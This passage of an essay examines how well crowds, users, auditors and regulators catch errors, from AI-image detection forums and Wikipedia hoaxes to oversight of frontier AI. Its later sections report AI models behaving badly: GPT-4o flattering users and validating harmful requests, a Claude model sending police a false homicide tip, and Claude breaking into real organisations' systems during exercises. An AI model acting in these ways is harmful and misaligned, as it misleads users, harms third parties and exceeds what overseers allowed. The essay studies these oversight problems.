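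Real audiences also raise false alarms. If a correct demonstration has a chance f of drawing an objection that reaches the viewer, silence multiplies the odds that the demonstration is correct by (1 − f)/(1 − d) instead. With d at 0.5 and f at 0.1, the factor falls from 2 to 1.8. If critics were just as likely to attack a disliked company's demonstration whether or not it had errors, f would equal d and their silence would not change the odds.

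An objection multiplies the odds by f/d, which is 1/5 with the same numbers. A viewer who was 80% confident drops to 44% on hearing one, while silence would have raised their confidence by only eight points. One objection can therefore outweigh a lot of silence, even before the viewer checks whether it is right.

### Why the number of views doesn't settle it

Videos with the same view count can have very different values of d. Suppose two videos have two million views each. In one, a bar in a chart is visibly too short, and one viewer in 100,000 notices and posts about it. That gives 20 objectors on average, so an objection is practically certain. In the other, staff typed prompts that the video doesn't show, and only one viewer in ten million has the means to discover this. The chance that anybody objects is then about 18%.

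An objection also has to reach the viewer. If a viewer has only a one-in-ten chance of hearing about an objection after someone makes it, d can't exceed 0.1, even for the visible chart error. Silence then raises this viewer's confidence from 80% to at most 81.6%, whether the video has two million views or two hundred million. A reporter who reads every reply and follows the right specialists could have a d close to 1 for the same error.

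Silence is also stronger evidence the longer it lasts. If an error takes three days on average to be found, as in the earlier calculation for Bing, and the news reaches everyone at once, t days of silence multiply the odds that a demonstration is correct by e^(t/3). A viewer who starts out 80% confident should be 85% confident after one quiet day and 97% confident after six. Bing's figures for Gap were wrong despite six quiet days. The calculation allows for an error in about 3% of such cases, but its assumptions were generous. Even organised fact-checking can be slow. Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked email from 2017, according to which Facebook took more than three days to mark a story after fact-checkers had disputed it.

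Viewers can estimate d better from their own past. They can list the errors since found in similar demonstrations and count how many they heard about within a week of the launch. This estimate will be too high, because the list leaves out errors that nobody has found. But someone who followed the Bing launch with interest and only learned about the Gap figures years later has at least one good reason not to rely on "I would have heard".

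## How accurate are crowds when they set out to find flaws?

A single objection can be stronger evidence than a long silence, but only if the people who object are usually right. Researchers can learn little about how often they are right from a launch audience, because nobody records what each viewer suspected. But some online crowds mainly look for flaws, and a few of them record how often they are right, so researchers can count their false alarms as well as their successes.

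### Real or AI?

On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, people post photos, videos and drawings, and other users argue about whether AI made them. Elmas (2026) examined nearly a year of these arguments in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*.

Some submitters want help with an item they can't judge, while others post challenges whose answers they already know. Elmas measured accuracy only on the challenges. Twelve hours after a challenge goes up, a bot turns the comments into a score from 0 (everyone thinks the item is real) to 1 (everyone thinks AI made it). It also asks the submitter privately for the answer. Elmas counted any score above 0.5 as a crowd judgment that AI made the item.

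Submitters confirmed the answer to only 329 of the 898 challenges, and only 309 drew enough comments for a score. That left 285 with both a confirmed answer and a score.

| | Community said AI | Community said real |
|---|---|---|
| AI made it (119) | 95 | 24 |
| Real (166) | 55 | 111 |

The community was right 206 times, or 72.3%. Somebody who called every item real would have scored 58%.

These 285 items are harder than what people usually see online, because submitters picked them as a challenge and the forum's rules exclude obvious cases. The "verified" answer is only the submitter's word, and the submitters who replied to the bot may have been those most confident about their material.

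Individual comments that gave a reason were right 66% of the time. A majority vote among the reasoned comments on each post did no better on average, at 64%. The majority was right on 85% of the 27 posts with at least four such comments, but on only 45% of the 20 posts with three. These samples are too small to establish how many commenters a post needs. Commenters can also read each other's answers before giving their own, so when ten of them agree, nine may be repeating the first.

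### What the commenters looked at

Elmas used several AI models to sort 10,745 comments by the kind of reason they gave. About 70% pointed to something visible or audible, such as a hand, a shadow or a voice. Only 3.9% traced the item to its source, for example by searching for earlier copies of the picture. Those commenters concluded "AI" 32% of the time, compared with 53% for all commenters. Looking for the source seems to have mainly helped commenters recognize real items, which was what this community most needed help with.

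Since February 2026 the bot has also written a short summary of each discussion, and 20.6% of 821 summaries mentioned a source. Elmas takes this as evidence that groups filter out weak arguments and keep strong ones. One person's successful search can settle a whole thread, but the summaries and comments aren't directly comparable. All but 47 of the summaries came from requests for help, whereas the comments also included replies to challenges, where a rule forbids posting the answer and looking it up may feel like cheating.

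Some increase would also occur without any filtering. If each comment independently has a 3.9% chance of citing a source, the chance that at least one of six does so is

1 − (1 − 0.039)^6 ≈ 21%

Pooling can't fully explain the rise in sources, because it should also have put visible and audible clues in nearly all the summaries, and they appeared in only 69%. The bot evidently left some arguments out. It is still unclear how much of the rise comes from better judgement.

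### More suspicion is not more skill

The community flagged 80% of the AI items, but it also flagged 33% of the real ones. The 80% alone doesn't show how well the community could tell them apart, because a person who labeled everything "AI" would find 100% of the AI items. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they flag something.

Suppose that each item gives the crowd an impression of how artificial it looks. For real items the impressions follow a normal curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For AI items the curve has the same width but a higher average, d′ (read "d prime"). The crowd says "AI" whenever the impression exceeds a threshold k. If Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x, then

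false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(k)

hit rate = 1 − Φ(k − d′)

A false-alarm rate of 55/166, or 0.33, puts k at about 0.436. A hit rate of 95/119, or 0.80, puts k − d′ at about −0.836. Subtracting gives

d′ = 0.436 + 0.836 ≈ 1.27

This is the crowd's sensitivity, which would be 0 if people were guessing. A neutral threshold would be halfway between the two averages, at about 0.64. The community's threshold is 0.20 lower, so the community leans towards calling things AI.

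The table shows what would happen on the same 285 items if only the threshold moved. The last row shows a more sensitive crowd for comparison.

| Crowd | d′ | AI items found | Real items flagged | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting (threshold 0.70 above neutral) | 1.27 | 47% | 9% | 73% |
| Neutral | 1.27 | 74% | 26% | 74% |
| r/RealOrAI (0.20 below neutral) | 1.27 | 80% | 33% | 72% |
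| Very suspicious (0.70 below neutral) | 1.27 | 91% | 53% | 66% |
| Neutral but more skilled | 2.00 | 84% | 16% | 84% |

The very suspicious crowd catches nine in ten AI items, but it is no better than the trusting crowd at telling AI items from real ones. Only the skilled crowd catches more AI items than r/RealOrAI while mislabeling fewer real ones as AI.

Something like a move down this table may have happened on the forum. Elmas writes in the introduction that accuracy declined over the year as suspicion grew, but the paper's own regression finds no significant fall (p = 0.22, so a trend at least this strong would turn up about one time in five if accuracy were steady). The odds that the community would flag a real item did rise, by about 16% a month. The odds that it would catch an AI item seem to have risen almost as fast, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance.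 A falling threshold for flagging, with unchanged sensitivity, would produce this pattern, but so could a change in the material, for instance if submitters began choosing stranger photographs.

A false-alarm rate of 33% does more damage where AI items are rare. On the forum, 42% of the tested items were AI-made, and a verdict of AI was right 63% of the time. If only one item in twenty were AI-made and the two rates stayed the same, the verdict would be right about 11% of the time:

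(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.33) ≈ 0.11

The same arithmetic applies to people who look for errors in demonstrations. If errors are rare, most complaints from even a fairly skilled crowd will be mistaken, and someone else will have to check and dismiss them.

### A real Monet with an AI label

On 12 May 2026 an anonymous artist who posts on X as SHL0MS shared a picture of water lilies, supposedly generated with AI "in the style of a Monet painting". The post carried X's "Made with AI" label and asked people to describe in as much detail as possible what made the picture inferior to a real Monet. Hours later, according to Fakewhale's *The Fake AI Image That Was Actually Monet* (2026), SHL0MS revealed that Claude Monet had painted it around 1915. The picture was a detail from a canvas in the Neue Pinakothek in Munich.

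PetaPixel's *Someone Shared a Real Monet Painting as AI and Asked for Critiques* (2026) reproduces many of the criticisms people made of the painting. One critic saw "no cohesion to the depth and color choices". Another complained that the reflections were noise and that "Monet actually understood how light behaves on water". A third drew the path their eye took across this painting and another Monet to argue that only the other was sensibly composed. Many critics deleted their replies after learning that the painting was real, but other users had saved screenshots.

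*6.7 million people thought they were ripping apart an AI-generated Monet painting* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a crowd so trained to detect artifice that it no longer recognised a real Monet. But 6.7 million was presumably the number of views, and most people who view a post never reply. Nobody seems to have counted the replies. Semafor's *Monet bait and switch sparks debate on art and AI* mentions hundreds of critics, while Creative Bloq's *How an 'AI' Monet painting fooled 7M people* (2026) mentions thousands. Even 7,000 hostile replies would be only about one for every thousand views.

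Some people did doubt the label. Lichtenberg quotes the oil painter Kendric Tonn, who disputed the criticism and called the picture "a very credible Monet", and the art historian A.V. Marraccini, who recognised a late Monet from the brushwork. *Sweet Prank* (2026), a post on the blog 40 Years In The Desert, describes the number of commenters who called the painting authentic early on as remarkable. That is one blogger's impression, but nobody has better figures. Others may have recognised the painting and scrolled past, or believed the label and liked the picture anyway. We can't tell what share of the audience fell for the trick without a count of the doubters and the silent.

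It is also a poor test of detection, because SHL0MS didn't ask whether AI had made the picture. The wording invited people to find flaws, and those who trusted the label could do so without judging whether it was true. Some of their complaints may have been reasonable, since the picture was a crop and anyone who disliked the composition was partly criticising a frame that Monet hadn't chosen. And with no AI picture for comparison, even a complete count would give only a false-alarm rate for one painting, with no hit rate.

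The replies show that a detailed list of faults is weak evidence that the faults exist. Once people believe that something is defective, some of them can explain why at length. Readers of a confident critique of an AI demonstration should look for a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "the announcement says 3.9%". They can't check a remark like "It lacks the mess of humanity", which one critic wrote of the Monet.

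### An AI picture is not an error

Judging whether AI made something is a different task from judging whether an AI's answer is right. Everyone who watched Microsoft's Bing demonstration knew that a chatbot had written the summary of Gap's results, but that didn't tell them the operating margin was wrong. The same applies to images, since a genuine photograph can have a false caption and an AI-made diagram can be accurate.

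People trace a picture's origin by looking for earlier copies, a watermark or the photographer, but they check whether an answer is true by comparing it with the world or with a reliable document. Someone who is good at noticing odd fingers in a picture has no particular advantage in checking a quarterly report, so the rates from r/RealOrAI don't measure how likely a crowd is to catch a false statement.

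The tasks overlap when a company misrepresents how it made a demonstration, as critics said Google did in its Gouda advertisement. The critics relied on an archived web page rather than the style of the prose.

### Panels that rate the news

Organised crowds are better at judging whether statements are true. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues asked 1,128 Americans to rate the accuracy of news articles from their headlines and opening lines. Each person rated 20 of 207 articles, all flagged by Facebook's software as likely to need a fact-check. Three professional fact-checkers researched the same articles, spending up to half an hour on each.

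The three professional fact-checkers all put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49% of the time, and the average correlation between their ratings was 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When a politically balanced group of 22 lay people could also see the publisher's name, their average rating correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.66. In 86% of random pairings of a true article with one that was not, a group of 26 rated the true one higher. Individual participants were often wrong, and Allen and colleagues warn against reading the group result as praise for individuals.

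This comparison slightly favors the crowd, because the fact-checkers' 0.62 measures agreement between individual fact-checkers, while the crowd's 0.66 measures agreement with the average of all three. An average contains less random error than a single rating, so it is easier to match.

*Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) used a fairer test, measuring how well each panel predicted the ratings of a single journalist who wasn't on it. The study used 368 articles, most from Allen's set and the rest from a study in which crowds had done worse. Some raters only opened and read the article. Others had to search for evidence and paste in the best link they found, and another group reviewed links the searchers had found.

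| What the lay raters did | To match one journalist | To match two | To match three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the article | 8 raters | More than 54 | More than 54 |
| Searched for evidence themselves | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Reviewed links found by others | 4 | 14 | More than 54 |

Searching for flaws made a large difference. Part of that difference may come from who stayed, since the people who dropped out were perhaps less careful. The search task needed 2,185 recruits to yield 622 who qualified, compared with 1,530 recruits for plain reading.

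The bottom row is more surprising. Reviewing shared links made people agree with one another more, yet a large group of them predicted a journalist less well than a large group of independent searchers. Resnick and colleagues explain this with a simple model:

rating = truth + group offset + individual noise

Averaging many ratings reduces noise because ratings that are too high cancel out ratings that are too low, but it doesn't reduce an error that everyone shares. These raters reviewed the same few links, so they may have shared blind spots that averaging couldn't remove.

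Crowds find fresh news harder to judge. CSMaP's *New Study*, from a research centre at New York University, reports that no simple way of combining ordinary users' verdicts came close to professional fact-checkers on recently published stories. In *A Modest Ox* (2021), CSMaP contrasts this task with the famous contest at a country fair in which the crowd's combined guesses gave a very accurate weight for an ox. Nobody was trying to mislead the crowd about the ox, but the writer of a false story wants readers to believe it. A company picks the best-looking examples for its launch video, so viewers also have a harder job than the crowd at the fair, even though the video isn't usually a deliberate deception.

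### Hoaxes on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors are volunteers who choose their own tasks, which makes them more like a launch audience. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied 21,218 hoax articles that editors had eventually exposed and deleted. Trusted editors inspect new articles in what Wikipedia calls a patrol. Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes during this patrol or within an hour, and 92% within a day. About 1% lasted more than a year.

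Only 8% of hoaxes survived their first day, but those that did had a 90% chance of surviving the next and a 50% chance of lasting at least another month. A first day without a warning therefore multiplies the odds that an article is genuine by 12.5 (1/0.08). A second day multiplies them by just 1.1 (1/0.90), because the remaining hoaxes are the ones people find difficult to spot. These figures leave out hoaxes that nobody has exposed, so the true factors are smaller.

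Hoaxes tended to disappear only slightly sooner from pages with more daily views. Those that lasted longer collected more views in total, and 24 of them passed 10,000. Chance would explain some of this, since a hoax that happens to escape notice keeps gaining views. The pattern also fits the idea that some hoaxes are harder to recognise, however many people read them.

Kumar and colleagues also showed people a hoax and a real article side by side and asked which was fake, without letting them search. They chose correctly 66% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A computer program that also considered the creator's editing history and mentions in other articles chose correctly 86% of the time. People tended to trust whatever looked like a proper Wikipedia article. Assigned inspection and access to an article's history therefore probably explain the patrol's speed better than careful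 reading does.

False details inside real articles are harder to find than whole invented articles. The philosopher P.D. Magnus planted small falsehoods in Wikipedia biographies of philosophers, and The Scholarly Kitchen's *48 Hours on Wikipedia* (2008) reports that editors corrected between a third and a half of them within two days. Magnus repeated the test in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023) and found "surprisingly similar results", although the site and its community had changed a good deal. Both tests were small, but they include falsehoods that nobody found, which the hoax figures leave out.

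Some false claims stay on Wikipedia for years. European Jewish Congress' *Wikipedia page on Warsaw death camp was 15-year old hoax* describes an article that wrongly said that a camp in Warsaw had gas chambers and that 200,000 people died there. The claims stayed up for most of 15 years and drew over half a million views in English. Wikipedia can be slow even after experts have published a correction elsewhere. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* reports that editors took a median of 228 days to deal with a citation to a retracted paper in the physical sciences and 2,720 days, more than seven years, in the life sciences.

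### Votes between two chatbots

The largest crowd that judges AI answers votes on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a question, and two models answer it side by side. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so reputation can't influence it. The paper's title suggests that voters have become harder to please, a change in threshold much like the one on r/RealOrAI.

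These voters choose the answer they prefer, and nobody asks them to find errors. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 votes on a similar French site, stresses that such rankings do not directly measure factual accuracy.

Style clearly goes along with winning. The blogger ascl1u, in *Chatbot Arena analysis*, tried to predict 98,000 votes from features such as length, bold text and flattery, without using the meaning of the answers. The predictions scored 0.656 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. LMSYS (2024), the organisation that ran the site at the time, tried to remove this influence from the ranking. Its model gives each chatbot a strength, s, and adds a term for the difference in style:

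P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + w × style difference))

The votes determine both the strengths and the weight w. If long, heavily formatted answers win more often regardless of which chatbot writes them, that advantage is counted in w rather than in the strengths. Arena reports that with this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models at the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

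Voters may still have been right to like the style, since a longer answer may contain more useful information and headings can make it easier to follow. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, which describes a similar adjustment for emotional tone, warns that a cheerful tone and a good answer may simply occur together.

Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* gives more direct evidence because it had crowd workers, experts and AI models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A reader can notice brevity and bad grammar without checking any facts. Arena says of its own votes that a long answer full of facts can seem thorough and win even though it contains more mistakes.

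Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, voters preferred an answer that got a line from *The Wizard of Oz* wrong. The 52% figure warrants some caution because Surge AI sells a competing ranking, and because which answer is better isn't always a matter of fact.

Votes reflect correctness to some extent, since a voter who knows the answer can reject a wrong one. But a chatbot's rank is a poor guide to whether any one of its answers is correct. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), which used an AI model to score Arena answers for factual accuracy, found that more capable models were more accurate on average, but that most of the variation in accuracy was between answers from the same model. A company can therefore pick a wrong answer for its launch video even if its chatbot deserves its high rank.

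## Can public scrutiny oversee frontier AI systems?

OpenAI and Anthropic both develop frontier systems, the most capable AI systems of their time. Public scrutiny of these systems means checks by outsiders who have no special access and no formal duty. It helped in April 2025, when ChatGPT's users noticed within days that an update had made it absurdly flattering, although the update had passed OpenAI's own tests. It had almost no chance in July 2026, when an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, because even the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them 81 days later.

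Companies and lawmakers both count on outsiders to find faults in these systems, but they give them different things to look at.

### Learning from release

OpenAI has long argued that it is safer to release AI gradually than to develop it in private and release it all at once. Sam Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) called for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". He argued that if each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, people and governments have time to see what AI does and write rules for it, and the company can correct its mistakes while they are small. *Our approach to AI safety*, which OpenAI published the same year, added that laboratory tests cannot predict every way in which people will use or abuse a system.

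The public's part in this plan is to use the system and complain when something goes wrong. Users are better placed to find faults than the audience of a launch video, because they choose the questions. They also outnumber the testers. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 10% chance of encountering it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. If each of them held one conversation, the fault would appear about 5,000 times that week, though somebody would still have to recognise it.

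The argument also assumes that a fault does modest, visible harm before it does serious harm, and that the company can withdraw the system. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but a company can't recall a model that people have downloaded. People also have to find the faults in one system before the next, more capable one arrives. Security flaws in large open-source projects last about four years on average, so faults that are equally hard to find would persist through several generations of AI models.

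OpenAI tried an early form of gradual release in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator it published in four sizes over nine months, smallest first. When it published the largest, it was reasoning from silence, because it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far but conceded that it could not know about every threat.

### Publishing the promises

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish documents that outsiders can compare. Each developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and must follow that framework. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played in them. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks.

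Readers can then compare the two documents for possible breaches without access to the model. For example, a developer might promise in its framework to apply a certain safeguard to any model with a certain dangerous ability. A release report that confirms the ability but omits the safeguard could indicate a breach. The law also requires the state's emergency services office to set up a channel for the public to report critical incidents. But only the attorney general can sue, and the fine is at most $1 million per violation.

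This arrangement is weak because each company writes its own promises and can make them vague enough to be hard to break. Developers may also black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from models used only inside the company, but the public doesn't see them.

The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, used the law in February 2026, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI was treating as its first with "high" cybersecurity capability. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards at that level against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, and alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. In its safety report for the model, OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only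 if a model could also work autonomously over long periods. The company replied that it was confident it had complied with the law, since neither its tests nor its internal experts had found that kind of autonomy.

A few people did this by reading carefully. It exposed a gap between what the framework appeared to commit OpenAI to and what OpenAI thought it had promised, but it didn't establish a breach. Outsiders can test a released model's autonomy, but no test can show what a company meant by an ambiguous sentence. The complaint was perhaps most useful as a reason to write the sentence more clearly.

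### The flattery that users caught

The strongest evidence that developers learn from releasing a system comes from a failure at OpenAI. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. Late in training, OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals reflect qualities such as whether a response is correct, safe and pleasant to read. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

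Each change to the model had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model showed what researchers call sycophancy. It praised users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Three kinds of check could have stopped the update. The first was OpenAI's standard test sets, which cover subjects such as mathematics, programming and personality. The results were generally good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The second was an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to a small share of its users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the new model. The third was a review by experienced staff, who talked to the model at length. Some of them said that it "felt"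 slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than these few people's concerns and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

A larger A/B test might well have given the same wrong answer with more precision, because the test measured whether people liked the responses, and people often like flattery. Someone who hears that their business plan is brilliant has little reason to press thumbs-down. After the release, however, users could compare responses. Someone who sees ChatGPT praise every stranger's plan in the same terms can tell that its praise is indiscriminate, which no single conversation could have shown.

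Users also ran small experiments. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes one person who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT wrote. The request was a deliberate test, like the planted errors in the experiments on chatbots, and ChatGPT's compliance showed that the fault could be dangerous as well as embarrassing.

OpenAI acted quickly, releasing and withdrawing the update in about five days. It started the rollout on Thursday 24 April, completed it on Friday, and spent the next two days watching early use and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as the company wanted. That night staff changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which removed much of the flattery. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took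 about 24 hours.

It is harder to say how much credit the public deserves. OpenAI mentions user feedback as one signal among several, and nobody outside the company can tell how soon it would have acted if users had said nothing. Users did have to notice the change unprompted, since OpenAI had expected it to be subtle and had not proactively announced it. Willison (2025) criticised the company's first statement about the episode as "relatively thin" and was delighted with the fuller one that came within days, but it is unknown whether such criticism led to the second statement.

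Users were also part of the cause. Their thumbs-up ratings had probably helped to make the model more flattering, and their complaints helped to get the result withdrawn. A rating records whether one answer pleased one person, while people who complain have usually considered whether the answer should have pleased them. A company that treats all public feedback as a single quantity may collect more ratings and overlook the complaints.

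The public outcry that got an update to GPT-4o withdrawn in April 2025 also concerned a sudden change. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, and the rollback restored an earlier version of the same model. If that version was still somewhat too agreeable, people would have found it hard to notice because they were used to it. Many had grown attached to it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August, users protested until the company brought the old model back. At least some of them were presumably defending the warmth that others had objected to in April.

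Still, the episode improved later tests. OpenAI committed to checking for sycophancy before each release and to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. The argument for gradual release predicts this kind of response, which came within about a week.

### A false tip in a spam folder

The Philadelphia case began at about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was visiting randomly chosen web pages, inventing a task for each and carrying it out. One page concerned an unsolved murder and had a police form for tips. Claude filled in the form, writing "I may have information regarding this case" and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" on a street the page mentioned. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia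 Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the text, along with Anthropic's remark that the website contained no description of the perpetrator.

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms in general. A person would probably have understood that a false witness statement does damage, but the model had to work that out for itself.

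Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* dates the call to the police to 7 October. Anthropic published its report two days later. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found the tip in their records and confirmed that the system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

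This run happened in an internal test, so no launch video would have shown it and no user of the released model would have encountered it. Outside Anthropic, only the police had the evidence, and it was in a spam folder. Even a detective who opened the message would have seen a vague tip much like those that real people send. The only clue in the message was its reference to a description that didn't exist, which only an attentive reader would find suspicious. A false sentence written in the style of an ordinary witness is harder to notice than absurd flattery, which any chatbot user can recognize.

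Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among several kinds of incident, including running commands on other people's servers and working around restrictions on data. Some involved websites of American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the known cases had minimal real-world impact. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names, readers have to take "minimal" on trust. They can judge the Philadelphia case for themselves mainly because the police issued their own statement.

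Disclosure laws would not necessarily have revealed the tip either. SB 53 limits "critical safety incidents" to events such as deaths, injuries and serious losses of control, and an unread message seems to fall well short of that, though Anthropic reported it anyway.

If a company published every log from every test, there would be too many for the public to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts (records of what a model did in a task). Someone who read one a minute without sleeping would need about 915 years. Many readers would also misjudge what they read. In the incidents behind that search, Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises, after being told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet connection. To recognise such a break-in,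 a reader has to notice that a computer the model treats as part of the exercise belongs to somebody else, and few people without security training could do that reliably.

### Checkers with more access

Several other groups could examine what the public can't. They differ in what they see, whether they are required to look, who pays them, and how free they are to report unwelcome findings.

| Checker | What they can see | Duty to check | Who pays | Independence from the company |
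|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Released systems, published documents | None | Nobody | High |
| Outside auditors | Whatever the contract allows | Set by contract | Usually the company | Weaker if the company can replace them |
| Bounty hunters | Usually a released or specially opened system | None | The company, for each accepted finding | High, but the company judges their claims |
| Regulators and government testers | What a law or an agreement lets them request | Set by law or by their mandate | Taxpayers | High, unless they rely on the company for information |
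| AI checkers | All the logs that somebody gives them | Constant while they run | Usually the company | Low if the company runs them |

In September 2026 six companies signed an accord on AI safety with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a self-regulatory plan built around independent audits and internal controls. The deadlines were set in December. By the end of the year, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim" to have an independent committee of the board review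 their compliance by the same day.

The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The listed deadlines also don't require auditors to publish their findings. A company could therefore meet the December deadline in full by signing a contract.

Auditors can be useful even before they read anything. In its first search for break-ins, Anthropic examined about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering files to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, staff discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's staff found this incident themselves, but they might not have gone back to the files if they had not been preparing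 to share them with an outsider.

Audits usually fail because the company being audited pays the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that under this system auditors found only 7% of plants above the legal limit for particles in their smoke, when 59% actually were. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

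Smoke is easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, so repeating a bad AI audit would be less likely to expose it. If anything, this makes it more important how auditors are chosen and paid. The accord's signatories could copy the Gujarat design by paying into a common fund that assigns the auditors.

A bounty pays outsiders for each fault they find, which gives them a reason to do dull work. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to defeat filters meant to stop a model from helping with chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations. Four participants got through all eight levels of the challenge, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

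The sponsor decides what counts as a fault, so a bounty directs attention to problems the company has already thought of. A bounty on chemical weapons would not have turned up the false police tip. Bounties also attract false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data-transfer program curl, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of worthless reports, many written with AI. The bounty had uncovered 87 confirmed security flaws, but by 2025 fewer than one report in twenty was genuine.

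A bounty could also cover ordinary mistakes in a demonstration. For decades, the computer scientist Donald Knuth has sent $2.56 to the first person to find each error in his books. A similar offer for a company's launch videos would give viewers a reason to check them against their sources. Spending a few thousand dollars this way would have been well worth it for Microsoft in the week of the Bing launch.

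A regulator with legal powers can keep a product off the market until the manufacturer provides the evidence it demands. The drug thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and although very many people took it, doctors did not publicly connect it with severe birth defects until late 1961. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve it since 1960 because she thought the manufacturer's evidence of safety was inadequate. She did not know about the birth defects at first. The German case shows the risk of relying on public use to reveal harm, since even severe, visible birth defects took four years to trace to the drug.

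Regulators can also fail even when they have all the powers they need. The Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. A regulator of frontier AI would be under similar pressure to rely on the developers, who employ many of the people able to check these systems.

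The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models with their developers' cooperation but can't forbid a release. It tested an unreleased configuration of Claude Mythos 5, without the security safeguards on Anthropic's generally available models, on an exercise in breaking into a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Ordinary users could not have learned this from the safeguarded product. But the test also caused the harm, because the institute had deliberately left the internet connection on, which was its practice at the time and has since changed.

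Only software can review hundreds of millions of transcripts. After discovering the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

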